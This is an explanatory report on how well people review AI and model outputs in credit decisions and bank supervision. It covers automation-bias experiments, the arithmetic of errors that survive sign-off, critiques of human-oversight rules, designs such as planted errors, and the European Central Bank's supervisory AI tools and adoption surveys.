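*Machine + Man*, a field experiment by Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), found that giving lenders more freedom to depart from a credit model improved their results. The experiment covered 428 suppliers that sell to other businesses on credit. The company Credit2B gives these suppliers a score and a recommended credit limit for each customer. The researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the suppliers a slider for moving the limits up or down and told them to use their expertise and private information. The other half saw only the model's figures, although they could still lend more or less than it recommended.

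Departures from the model's limits grew 18% more among suppliers with the slider than in the control group. These suppliers did not lend more in total, but made many small cuts and a few large increases, and moved credit towards customers the model rated riskier. Over the next two months, payment defaults nevertheless fell 13% more in their portfolios than in the control group's. The main measure of default was an invoice becoming up to 30 days late, which is much milder than a bank loan going bad.

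The slider helped mainly with private companies that had neither public accounts nor social media pages. It made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private companies with social media pages. This suggests that the suppliers helped because they had information the model lacked. They adjusted limits most for newer customers, and told the researchers that they investigate customers closely at the start of a relationship, when the model has few past transactions to learn from.

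Discretion worsened payment performance where many suppliers competed for the same customer. Orders rose, however, so suppliers may have accepted more risk to win sales. A bank's relationship manager faces a similar temptation when signing a credit memo, because the person who knows the client best may also have the most to gain from approving the loan. The main result also calls for caution because the follow-up was short and Costello served on Credit2B's advisory board.

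Less rigorous evidence from a Chinese lender to small businesses supports the same conclusion. The lender had people decide on loans until 2020, used AI alone from 2021 to mid-2023, and then had loan officers decide with AI recommendations, according to *The value of Man in AI and Man* (2026), a set of slides on the case. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, found that officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they used more soft information, knowledge that does not fit easily into a table. Another set of slides, *Discussion* (2026), gives examples from the officers' written comments, including family support and an explanation for a lawsuit. Officers added less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's. The 2025 study had no random assignment, so officers may have written more about loans where they would have done well anyway.

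*Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment in car lending in which loans underwritten by an algorithm earned 10.2% higher profits and had 6.8% lower default rates than those underwritten by people. People performed about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complex ones. This is consistent with the slider experiment, in which people used their discretion alongside a model instead of replacing it. A car buyer's application also probably contains most of what the underwriter knows, whereas a supplier may have learned more by visiting the customer.

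Instructions can affect how well people use a recommendation. In another field experiment, reported in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu of Arizona State University found that loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically. Giving reviewers the authority to disagree may help little if their organisation treats every disagreement as a delay.

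### Bankers and auditors who misjudge advice

People who reject a machine's advice more often do not necessarily review it better. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment run for the European Commission with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant made 12 choices, each between two applicants for a loan or a job. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or decided how much borrowed money to return, and participants earned more if the person they chose performed well.

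One group decided without AI. A second received grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third received grades from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on its AI could lead them to discriminate.

Participants did not follow either AI very often, and they followed both at the same rate. Even when an applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, and having an AI did not raise their earnings.

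The generic AI still influenced them. Participants without an AI had favoured women, while those with the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians. People can therefore ignore most of a system's advice and still be swayed by its bias, because a small influence in the same direction adds up over thousands of choices. This also explains why two Commission summaries seem to disagree. EU Policy Lab (2024) emphasised that overseers largely ignored the advice, while EU Policy Lab (2025) emphasised that they were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one.

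The experiment is weaker evidence about document review because participants could not discover that a particular grade was wrong. They saw six characteristics of each applicant and could not ask questions or look anything up. Interviews with 13 of them suggest that they felt their work lacked feedback on whether past decisions had turned out well and guidance on when to override an AI.

Auditors can also reject good advice for reasons unrelated to its quality. In an experiment that Illinois CPA Society (2026) describes, a company's managers proposed an aggressive discount rate, the rate that converts future income into a value today. A valuation specialist gave every auditor the same warning about the rate, but relied more on AI in some cases than in others. Before judging the rate, some auditors had to write about their weakest skills, which often included digital ones. Gies Business (2026)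 reports that auditors who feel their AI skills are inadequate defensively give less weight to high-quality advice based on AI. A reviewer who reacts this way might reject a correct warning about a borrower, yet would look independent if judged by the number of overrides.

### People who edit finished drafts

*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) studied people who tested AI systems for faults and reported what they found. When AI drafted the reports, participants submitted 150 of 160 without edits. The AI-drafted reports had a median length of 52 words, against 16 in the comparison condition, but one participant admitted, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it."

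*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* gives editing figures for 960 notes from a pilot of software that drafts notes from doctors' conversations with patients. Doctors left 143 of the notes (15%) unchanged, and the median note had 9% of its words changed. The average for individual doctors ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, so some signatories may check the same software's drafts carefully and others hardly at all.

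Neither figure measures how often reviewers miss errors, because an unedited draft may be correct and a heavily edited one may still contain the wrong dose or the wrong year's profit. Labels may also affect how much reviewers edit. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) found that experts made a significantly different number of edits depending on who they believed had written a text. It also cites experiments in which evaluators preferred texts labelled as human-written to identical texts labelled as AI-generated. If a bank judges its reviewers by how much they edit, it will partly be measuring their opinion of AI.

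Review can remove most serious errors under good conditions. *For the record* cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed notes made by speech recognition. Clinicians can compare a note with what they remember of the appointment. Credit officers have often never dealt with the company described in the memo they are approving, so they have to get that knowledge from the file.

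### When a confident suggestion is wrong

Some of the largest drops in accuracy come from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The figures were 81% and 25% for moderately experienced readers, and 82% and 46% for very experienced readers. Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong.

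A radiography study found much smaller losses in accuracy. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants gave a diagnosis before and after seeing the AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6 points. Giving a diagnosis first may have protected participants, but the two studies used different images, readers and displays, so the comparison cannot establish the cause.

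People outside medicine also differ in how readily they follow wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that 9.0% of a sample of the general public followed wrong advice, compared with 3.9% of cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The experiment measured only this kind of error, so it does not show whether the cadets were also better at noticing problems the AI had missed.

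*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), which covers research on AI systems that explain their outputs, lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the studies that found it used online workers, who are paid per task and have little reason to be careful. The effect was much weaker, or absent, when experts did work resembling their own. These numbers are small, however, and the survey's breakdown of the nine studies adds up to ten. In the mammogram experiment, radiologists showed automation bias even on a familiar task. Professional experience probably reduces automation bias, but a supervisor should not assume that it removes it.

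### How many errors remain after sign-off

Suppose a bank produces 200 drafts with ten checkable claims each, and 2% of the claims are wrong. The 2,000 claims then include 40 errors. If reviewers catch 60% of them, they correct 24 and approve the other 16.

In general, with *N* drafts, *k* claims per draft, an error rate *e* and a catch rate *c*, the expected number of signed errors is

*S* = *Nke*(1 − *c*).

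The table varies the catch rate. Its last column assumes that errors and catches are independent.

| Catch rate | Errors caught | Errors signed | Drafts signed with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 40 | 37 |
| 30% | 12 | 28 | 26 |
| 60% | 24 | 16 | 15 |
| 80% | 32 | 8 | 8 |
| 90% | 36 | 4 | 4 |
| 95% | 38 | 2 | 2 |

The reviewer with 15 minutes for 50 claims could expect to do no better than the 30% row. To sign off on fewer than one error in the whole batch, reviewers would have to catch more than 97.5% of the errors. The 2% error rate is close to what Luo and colleagues measured in investment memos, but the 60% catch rate is an assumption. Omitted risks would add to these figures.

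Better software reduces the number of errors in the bank's signed memos only if reviewers keep checking. If the software's error rate halves to 1%, the batch contains 20 errors, and reviewers who still catch 60% of them miss eight. If reviewers relax and catch only 20%, they miss 16, the same number as before the software improved.

Reviewers can add errors too. The 200 drafts contain 1,960 correct claims, and a reviewer who wrongly changes 1% of them creates about 20 new errors. With the 16 errors that review misses, the total is about 36, only slightly fewer than the original 40. At a 60% catch rate, review adds more errors than it removes if reviewers wrongly change more than about 1.2% of correct claims. The bankers who lost money by disregarding good advice show that this could happen. Wrong changes are probably rarer when each claim has a source that the reviewer can open.

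### Green's case against relying on oversight

Some critics think requiring human review can make matters worse. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that these policies assume, without testing, that people can do this job, and that the evidence suggests they mostly cannot.

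The second flaw is that a rule requiring human approval gives false reassurance if people cannot reliably correct the algorithm. An agency can use the rule to justify a tool it would consider too unreliable to run alone. When the tool causes harm, blame falls on the person who operated it, even though the agency chose it and the vendor built it.

In the example above, a bank's board might refuse to issue 200 memos with 40 wrong claims, but agree if an officer will sign each one. The officers, with 15 minutes per memo, would then approve most of the errors. The board would have accepted the tool because of a safeguard that nobody had tested, and it could blame the officer who signed if a loan went bad.

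Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review that justification before the agency adopted the tool.

The best reply to the evidence against reviewers is that it comes largely from studies of people in a weak position. A reviewer with private information, enough time and the authority to refuse can add what the machine cannot. The slider experiment supports this for information and authority, since suppliers given more control improved on the model where it had the least information. Green himself accepts that some overrides have improved decisions. Abolishing review would lose these gains and remove a person who might notice that a tool is being used on a kind of bank it was not built for.

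This reply is much stronger for some reviewers than for others. An inspector who has questioned a bank's managers and read its loan files knows things that a drafting system may not, while a senior official who receives a finished decision with a two-page summary usually knows less than the system did. Calling both "human oversight" hides this difference. The reply also doesn't refute Green's point about evidence, because an authority still has to find out whether its own reviewers have the time and information to catch errors.

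The authority can ask whether it would accept the tool's raw error rate if reviewers caught only 30% of errors. If so, sign-off is a useful extra check. If not, the case for the tool depends on the reviewers, and the authority should measure how well they catch errors before relying on them.

### Evidence for different forms of sign-off

#### Judging before seeing the draft

Under this design, an analyst reads the main documents and writes down a provisional rating and the most important risks before opening the AI's text. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which asking people to decide before seeing a recommendation reduced over-reliance, and Green also considers this approach promising. The smaller losses in the radiography study fit this result.

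Reading the documents first also helps analysts catch omissions. An analyst who has noted Halden's bond while reading the accounts will notice that the draft leaves it out. But this reading takes up some of the time that the software was supposed to save, so a bank could reserve it for large or risky loans.

Links to sources take less effort to provide but help reviewers less. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link that opens the exact line in the accounts makes it easy to check a copied figure. It helps little with a conclusion such as "debt is moderate", which the reviewer can only check by redoing much of the analysis.

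#### Planted errors

A bank can estimate its own reviewers' catch rate, though imprecisely, by inserting known errors into some drafts and counting how many they find. If it plants 50 and they find 30, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 72%. For the batch with 40 real errors, that range means reviewers would sign off on between 11 and 22 of them.

*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes an experiment in which machine-learning researchers look for 36 errors inserted into a paper that AI agents wrote. Everyone receives the same paper and code, but only some participants get help from an AI auditing agent. A supervisor could test its analysts in the same way, by giving them identical drafts and varying the time or tools they have.

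Planted errors must resemble real ones, including missing paragraphs as well as wrong numbers, or the measured catch rate will be too high. Someone must also keep a list of the planted errors and remove them before anyone uses the document. Planting errors may also improve reviewers' performance by keeping them alert, because people who find errors more often have more reason to look, but these studies support using planted errors only to measure performance.

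#### A second reviewer

A second reviewer can catch many of the errors the first one misses if the two work independently. If each catches 60% of errors, the first review would reduce 40 errors to 16, and the second would reduce those to 6.4. But reviewers who know there are two checks may rely on each other and become less careful. If both catch rates fell to about 37%, the second reviewer would add no benefit, because the two checks together would leave as many errors as a single check at 60%.

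*The effects of work division and technology on auditor engagement and performance* found that accounting students performed significantly worse when they shared work with a colleague than when they shared it with a tool or worked alone, apparently because they were less engaged. This gives some reason to worry about adding a second reviewer, but the evidence is indirect because the students divided a task and did not check each other's work. A second reviewer who cannot see the first one's comments should be closer to independent.

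The second reviewer could also be a machine. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran several AI systems on them. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, because they missed different errors. The seven errors that they all missed were omissions. Litvak did not count false alarms, so it is unclear how much time a person would waste checking them on the combined list.

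Results vary widely with the model and the instructions. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two older models found only 12.1% of 145 verified errors in manuscripts. Telling them to verify the content raised this to 22.2%. Under the ordinary prompt, neither model found any of the reversed trends, such as a text describing a rise where the data showed a fall, which would be a serious gap in reviewing a credit memo.

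#### Logged overrides

Supervisors in the SREP already have to explain in writing why they depart from the anchor score. Applying the same rule to AI drafts would create a record of what reviewers changed and why. The Chinese lending study shows how useful such a record can be, because researchers used the officers' comments to work out what kind of knowledge added profit. If the record also included outcomes, it would give reviewers the feedback that participants in the European experiment wanted.

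It is less certain whether the rule improves decisions. Green notes that requirements for written reasons, or for a superior's approval of an override, still need evaluation. They could discourage justified disagreement, because accepting the draft takes one click while rejecting it requires a written explanation and perhaps a meeting. Asking for a short reason in both cases would reduce that imbalance. A log of overrides also omits errors that nobody noticed, so measuring the share of errors that reviewers catch requires planted errors or a later audit.

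#### Warnings

Warnings are the easiest safeguard to add, but their results are mixed. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports three experiments in which people classified tissue samples, and concludes that a warning made them less likely to pick up the AI's bias. But the generic AI still shifted the choices of the European bankers and recruiters, who also received a warning. A specific warning, such as one that the system often confuses annual and quarterly figures, would probably help more than a general one because the reviewer would know where to look.

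Asking analysts to judge a case before they see the machine's draft is the best-supported way to reduce over-reliance, and planting errors in drafts is the most direct way to test whether any review design works. A supervisor with limited time could use the first method only for the highest-risk cases and plant errors in a small share of all drafts.

### How far the results apply to bank examiners

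Examiners differ from most of these participants in ways that should help them. They work on the same banks for months, can demand documents, have no loan to sell, and sign their conclusions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, so signing may make examiners more careful if they expect someone to check their work.

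An examiner who accepts the software's mild assessment of a bank may wait years to learn whether it was wrong, whereas a supplier learns within weeks whether a customer has paid. Most banks never fail, so many mistaken assessments will have no visible consequence. Examiners therefore get few chances to learn when to trust the software.

The numbers from medicine do not apply to bank supervision. The mammogram experiment used wrong suggestions in 30% of the later cases, far above the 2% assumed for draft claims. Copied figures should also be easier to check than mammograms, because a reviewer can look them up in the source report. Judging a bank's management or the value of building land is more like reading a mammogram, because the evidence is ambiguous and a confident suggestion can sway the reviewer.

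Researchers plan more direct tests with finance professionals. In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters propose two experiments and predict that auditors who use generative AI will feel less motivated by the work itself and that their judgement will suffer. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists register experiments in advance, lists a two-stage study that aims to recruit 200 to 300 loan officers, loan processors and underwriters. For examiners, the nearest equivalent would be a trial in which a supervisor gives its own staff old bank files with AI drafts containing planted errors and omissions, and varies whether staff see the draft before or after forming a view.

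## What supervisors report from systems in use

Supervisors have published how much time some of their AI tools save and roughly how many people use them, but they have published little about how often the tools are wrong. Almost all of this evidence is self-reported. Most of the tools find, sort or translate information. Very few authorities report that AI is fully in place for assessing banks' solvency and liquidity.

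### What the European Central Bank's tools do

The ECB has been building its own supervisory technology, or suptech, since about 2020. The ECB (2022) reported that over a dozen tools that had been only concepts two years earlier were in use by late 2022. ECB supervisor Elizabeth McCaul put the total at 14 applications and platforms, with more than 3,500 users at the ECB and national authorities, according to PostTrade 360's *Harnessing AI to make better human supervisors*. The user count doesn't distinguish daily users from people who have opened a tool once.

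The fullest description is in Hoppe (2025), *Benefits from advanced technology infrastructure in supervision*, an article in the ECB's own newsletter. The table covers six of the tools. Hoppe leaves out Medusa, so the Medusa row is based on a summary by the consultancy iason and commentary by ecbwatch, in *AI Principles*.

| Tool | Job | Finds, predicts or drafts? | Published evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
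| Agora | Holds supervisory data in one place and answers questions about it | Finds | Open to ECB and national supervisors |
| Athena | Translates, searches and summarises documents | Finds and drafts | An example from on-site inspections |
| Delphi | Follows market indicators and news about banks | Finds | Accounts differ on when it came into use |
| Medusa | Manages supervisors' findings about banks | Finds, as far as the summary goes | Described as in use |
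| Heimdall | Checks questionnaires about proposed bank managers | Finds | Widespread since late 2023, with processing times |
| Navi | Draws networks of owners and exposures | Finds | Examples from merger and ownership cases |

None of these accounts gives an error rate for any of the six.

Agora used to require some understanding of programming, as McCaul acknowledged. Hoppe reports that supervisors can now "chat" with the data without writing queries, which opens Agora to more people but can also introduce errors. An analyst who writes a query knows whether it measures growth over a quarter or over a year. If the analyst instead types "which banks' developer loans are growing fastest?", the software chooses the period. The figures will be correct for that period even if the analyst meant a different one, so the mistake would be hard to notice unless Agora also displayed how it had interpreted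 the question.

According to the ECB's *Suptech* (2023), Athena began as a platform for finding, extracting and comparing information. It now also writes answers to inspectors' questions. During an inspection, a bank may hand over hundreds of documents in its national language. Athena translates them into English, and inspectors can choose the relevant ones and submit a list of questions. Athena answers from those documents and cites its exact sources. If the originals are in Greek, an inspector who doesn't read Greek can check an answer against the English translation but can't check the translation itself. A colleague from the national authority could do that, if the team sets aside time for it.

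Heimdall has the most specific published result. When a bank wants to appoint a board member, it sends the supervisor a questionnaire about the candidate. Heimdall translates the questionnaire, compares the answers with a set of criteria and flags possible problems for a person to assess. Hoppe writes that most of the ECB's supervisory decisions concern such appointments. He reports that the average assessment time fell from 109 days in 2023 to 97 days in 2024, and that Heimdall contributed to the improvement.

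That is a reduction of 11%, and nobody has published how much of it came from the software. The number and difficulty of cases may have changed between the two years, and much of the time may be spent waiting for banks to answer questions. Heimdall was also already in place before 2023. Reuters' *Norse god Heimdall joins ECB* (2022) covered its launch in July 2022, more than a year before its use became widespread. A faster process could also let through more unsuitable managers. To test for this, the ECB could have specialists assess a sample of questionnaires without seeing Heimdall's flags and compare the two lists. The test would cover only what the questionnaires contain, and a candidate with something to hide may leave it out.

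Navi has a similar limit, because it can't draw a link that is missing from its data. It draws the links between a bank and its owners, which should help with ownership chains too complex to follow in a table. Supervisors can hide holdings below a chosen size and run algorithms that look for hidden patterns. They can also trace which banks have exposures to a fund or insurer in trouble.

Delphi comes closest to early warning. In May 2025, Hoppe listed it among the applications supervisors were still working on, but he also described supervisors using it to follow market indicators and news. Alerts based on social media were still planned. Five months later, in the speech *Artificial intelligence and supervision* (Machado, 2025), the ECB's Pedro Machado described both Delphi and Medusa as in use, according to ecbwatch. Neither Hoppe nor iason mentions a test of Delphi on past bank distress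 like the one published for Cassandra, the headline-based prototype.

Medusa's published description is the least detailed. A tool that manages findings, which are weaknesses that supervisors record at a bank and tell it to fix, could only organize them. It could also suggest wording or rank findings by severity, which would give it much more influence over what a bank has to do.

Some of the ECB's less prominent tools may affect outcomes more than its better-known ones. According to McCaul, GABI generates and improves regression models on a large scale, so it is a prediction tool. The stress-test portal automatically flags unusual values in banks' submissions. OSICredit, which went live in 2020, helps inspectors choose loan files, and Hoppe writes that its machine learning can pick out files of particular interest. At the invented bank with the developer loans, such a tool might have led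 inspectors to the outdated land valuations sooner. But inspectors don't read unselected files, so they will rarely discover what the software missed. They can estimate this by also reading some files chosen at random. The random sample also lets them estimate the share of bad loans in the whole loan book, which files picked for being suspicious will overstate.

Outside opinion of the ECB's systems is mostly anecdotal. According to ecbwatch, banks privately complain of continuing mistakes, glitchy interfaces and slow decisions, though ecbwatch also credits the ECB with taking the technology seriously. The complaints are about the ECB's IT in general, not its AI tools specifically.

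### A risk review in less than a day

A central bank told researchers at S&P Global and the firm Digital Transformation Solutions (DTS) that an AI agent cut the time for a risk review from one week to less than a day. The researchers, Fernández, Charnay and colleagues, interviewed officials at six supervisory authorities in confidence, and their article doesn't name the central bank. The agent identifies the areas where a supervised institution looks riskiest and suggests next steps to an analyst. According to the article, it also widens the range of risks under review because it finds issues that people checking by hand might miss.

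If a week means five working days, the time saving is at least 80%. Some of it could come from removing dull work, such as copying figures between systems. Some could also come from the analyst reading fewer of the original documents, which would make omissions harder to notice. The article doesn't report how many reviews were done, how many leads were false, or how these reviews compare with those done the old way. "Might miss" also describes only a possibility, and one documented case of a risk that only the agent had found would be stronger evidence.

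Other authorities also report time savings. Italy's securities regulator, CONSOB, cut the time for an analysis of green bond disclosures from four hours to ten minutes, according to Fernández and colleagues. At the ECB, more than a hundred software robots carry out routine tasks up to 15 times faster than people. That figure is the best case, and most such robots probably follow fixed rules without any AI.

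Fernández and colleagues found that supervisors mainly use agents for low-risk tasks, such as summarising meetings, helping with code or supporting legal staff. Within supervision itself, agents mostly act as reviewers that give guidance to inspectors. Some authorities are building an agent for each data source and a central chatbot that queries them all, and several plan to use agents in reviews of banks' assets as well.

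In June 2026 Nikhil Rathi, chief executive of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), said it was exploring agents as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets, where it handles a billion rows of data a day, according to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026). The aim is to tackle market abuse faster, with agents working alongside supervisors' judgement. The FCA also plans to use generative AI to speed up authorisations and sort information from firms. It has a strong reason to save labour, because it will soon take on anti-money-laundering supervision of about 60,000 businesses, in addition to regulating the conduct of roughly 35,500 firms.

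The FCA's plan deals with market abuse rather than bank distress, but false alarms are a problem in both. With a billion rows a day, a system that wrongly flagged only one row in ten million would produce 100 false alarms daily. An agent that investigated each alert and passed on only the serious ones would spare staff most of that work. Staff would need to check a sample of the alerts it dismissed, because otherwise no person would see them.

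### Why surveys of adoption disagree

Two surveys with similar dates seem to differ widely on how many authorities use AI. Fernández and colleagues report that 2% of the 148 authorities in the State of SupTech Report 2025 had generative AI in sustained use. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) covers 130 authorities from October 2025 to January 2026, and about 28% of them reported some use of AI agents. Agents are newer and usually run on generative AI, so one would expect the second figure to be lower.

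Most of the difference comes from the stage of adoption at which each figure starts. In the first survey, 36% of authorities said generative AI was not yet applicable to their work, 30% were exploring it, 16% had pilots, 16% had limited deployment and 2% had sustained deployment with continuous improvement. The Cambridge figure includes all respondents at the pilot stage or beyond. On that basis, the figure for generative AI is 34% in the first survey and 52% in the Cambridge data.

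The remaining gap of 18 percentage points may reflect who answered each survey and which tools they had in mind. An authority could think of its inspectors' tools in one survey and the writing assistant on every employee's computer in the other. World Bank staff write in a contribution to the Cambridge report that basic generative tools have spread widely among employees of authorities in emerging and developing economies. But they found that only a limited number of these authorities appeared to use AI for core supervisory tasks as of mid-2025.

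The Cambridge report uses "agent" only for systems that plan steps and call tools. Thirty-four authorities reported at least piloting agents, while Fernández and colleagues found only a handful of supervisors testing them. Some of the 34 probably counted assistants that answer questions but don't plan or act.

The Cambridge report's figures for individual tasks are more useful for judging how much bank supervisors use AI. The table gives figures for the tasks closest to a bank supervisor's work. The last column combines pilots and full deployment, and excludes authorities to which the task doesn't apply.

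| Task | Authorities answering | In pilot | Fully deployed | Using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision and inspection processes | 108 | 21 | 5 | 24% |
| Automation of regulatory reporting | 110 | 19 | 5 | 22% |
| Monitoring of risks to the whole system | 107 | 17 | 4 | 20% |
| Prudential, solvency and liquidity risk | 89 | 10 | 5 | 17% |
| Stress tests of the whole system | 98 | 9 | 4 | 13% |

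Early-warning models like those tested on past failures would fall mainly under the fourth row, which covers assessing whether banks are solvent and liquid. Only five authorities report full deployment there. More than twice as many authorities report using agents as report using any AI for this task, so most of those agents must do something else.

Who takes part also affects the results. The Cambridge centre distributed its questionnaire through partner organisations, direct contacts and LinkedIn, and it warns that institutions more engaged with AI may have been more likely to respond. Only 58 of the 130 authorities in its sample described themselves as banking or prudential regulators, a category that overlaps with others such as central banks. Prenio surveyed members of an informal suptech network, who are probably more interested in the subject than most. IOSCO (2026), the international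 body for securities regulators, surveyed 49 jurisdictions on suptech, but its results are more relevant to markets than to banks.

These totals are a poor guide to any particular authority. The Cambridge centre published only anonymised, aggregated answers, and just two of its 130 respondents operate in North America, so its figures don't show what the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation is doing. The 16 respondents from Asia and the Pacific are too few to show where Singapore or Hong Kong stands, and the combined answers of the 35 from Europe don't isolate the Bank of England. In Latin America and the Caribbean, one of 32 authorities (3%) had begun to scale AI up, but the report doesn't name it, so readers can't tell whether it was Brazil's.

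Surveys of all suptech show much higher adoption because the term also covers ordinary reporting software. Central Banking's *Supervisors widely use suptech tools for data collection and validation* reports that 21 of 33 supervisory institutions used suptech, 20 of them to collect or validate data, and that AI was much less common. Starling Insights' *Closing the Gap in AI-Powered SupTech* (2026) cites the State of SupTech Report, in which 85% of authorities in advanced economies and 53% in emerging and developing ones used suptech. In the latter group, 30% were piloting AI tools or using them on a limited basis, up from 17% a year earlier.

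Some of the growth may come from better counting. The World Economic Forum (2025), citing the same report, says the number of authorities with at least one suptech tool rose from 54 in 2022 to 197 in 2025. The survey covered only 148 authorities, so the count presumably includes other sources, and a wider search would find more users even if no authority had adopted a new tool.

### Are supervisors moving too slowly?

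Fernández and colleagues argue that supervisors risk falling behind the banks they oversee. They say supervisors who lack experience with AI may be unable to assess the models banks use, and those who rely on periodic returns may notice new risks too late when banks manage their exposures in real time. In the State of SupTech survey, 54% of authorities said they had insufficient capability to assess or oversee AI-based tools and models, and 56% reported limited capacity to supervise technology-driven innovation.

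The Cambridge report similarly argues that regulators must adopt agents to match the systems they oversee, according to Devdiscourse's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns*. The report compares the 28% of authorities using agents with 52% of financial firms, and calls the difference a regulatory blind spot.

DTS probably gains when supervisors spend more on technology, though that does not make the figures wrong. It owns GovSpace, a digital platform for the public sector that catalogues suptech products. It also publishes the State of SupTech Report with the team behind the Cambridge SupTech Lab's *The SupTech Pulse bi-weekly newsletter 16*, and one of its representatives helped write the article that uses the survey to argue for more investment.

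The article's headline comparison also overstates the proportional gap between supervisors and financial institutions. It compares the 2% of supervisors with sustained use of generative AI to the 30% of financial institutions with full deployment, a 15-fold difference. Including the next category for each, limited deployment for supervisors and use in specific teams for firms, raises the shares to 18% and 73%, so supervisors are still far behind, but by a factor of about four.

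Lagging behind banks in adopting AI matters only if it makes supervision worse. A supervisor has to understand the risks of a bank's customer chatbot but doesn't need a chatbot of its own. Using AI does teach staff something about its faults, which ecbwatch counts among the benefits of the ECB's programme, but summarising documents with Athena doesn't teach an inspector to validate a credit model. Fernández and colleagues themselves accept that supervisors don't need to match banks' technology fully.

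In the Cambridge report, World Bank staff describe a consensus among the authorities they spoke to that AI should add to supervisors' judgement without replacing it. They warn that relying on AI too much could severely reduce the effectiveness of supervision and damage an authority's reputation. They also say supervisors must keep the final say and be able to explain their reasons. Starling Insights' *Balancing Innovation with Caution in Supervision* (2025) summarises Machado's speech, which similarly argued that human judgement must stay central.

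Authorities also have practical reasons to go slowly. Many have fragmented data and old IT systems, and 46% of those in the Cambridge survey use no cloud computing. The authorities with more advanced uses had generally been experimenting with AI for six to eight years. Staff of the Inter-American Development Bank add that an authority first needs sound risk-based supervision and the legal power to collect data beyond banks' basic accounts. Without these, AI would mostly speed up the analysis of poor data.

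*Making Suptech Work* (Gambacorta, Lauridsen and colleagues, 2025) studied 112 authorities in 97 countries and followed their tools from first concept to full deployment. Fernández and colleagues cite its finding that authorities using public cloud services were about 47% more likely to have working AI tools. Cloud services may make AI easier to run, but a rich authority with skilled staff is also more likely to have both cloud services and AI tools. The study explains which authorities adopt suptech but doesn't measure whether they then supervise banks better, so it can't settle how fast authorities should adopt it.

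The right pace of adoption probably differs by task. Tools for translating documents and searching data save time immediately, and staff can check the results against the original, so adopting them slowly wastes staff time. The case for waiting is stronger for tools that select which banks or loan files people examine, because their mistakes stay hidden for longer. Authorities could still test these tools now by running them alongside the existing process without acting on their output. The comparison with banks is a weak guide here, because a bank that adopts a tool too early mostly risks its own money, while a supervisor may miss the same weakness at many banks.

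### Error rates, overrides and missed banks

In the Cambridge survey, 63% of authorities found it difficult to measure the value of AI, which helps to explain why published results concentrate on time, which is easy to measure. Reporting also favours success. The Cambridge report notes that the people who answer the survey for a firm often championed its AI projects and have reasons to report good outcomes. The same probably applies to authorities, which also have little reason to announce a failed pilot. Of the 304 AI tools in the GovSpace catalogue, 39% are prototypes or proofs of concept, and the figures don't show how many will go into service.

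An error rate requires someone to establish the right answer, which is hard when nobody knows all the risks at a bank. One solution is to have an analyst repeat some of the agent's reviews without seeing its results. Suppose that, over ten reviews, the agent finds 30 genuine risks, the analyst finds 25, and 20 of these are the same. The agent has then found 20 of the analyst's 25, or 80%. If it also finds 80% of all risks, the total is about 30/0.8 = 37.5. Together the two found 35 different risks, so they probably both missed two or three. In general, with *a* risks found by the agent, *h* by the human and *m* by both, the estimated total is

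*N* = *ah*/*m*.

The formula works only if the agent and the analyst miss risks independently. If both tend to overlook the same well-hidden problems, it underestimates the number of missed risks. Even so, ten duplicate reviews would take the unnamed central bank about ten weeks of one analyst's time and would reveal far more about its agent than the time saved does. The analyst's list would also show which kinds of risk the agent tends to miss.

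Overrides are easier to count, since software can record every change a person makes to a draft or flag. But a low count can mean either that the software is accurate or that reviewers are inattentive, so an authority would also need to publish the share of deliberately planted errors that its reviewers catch.

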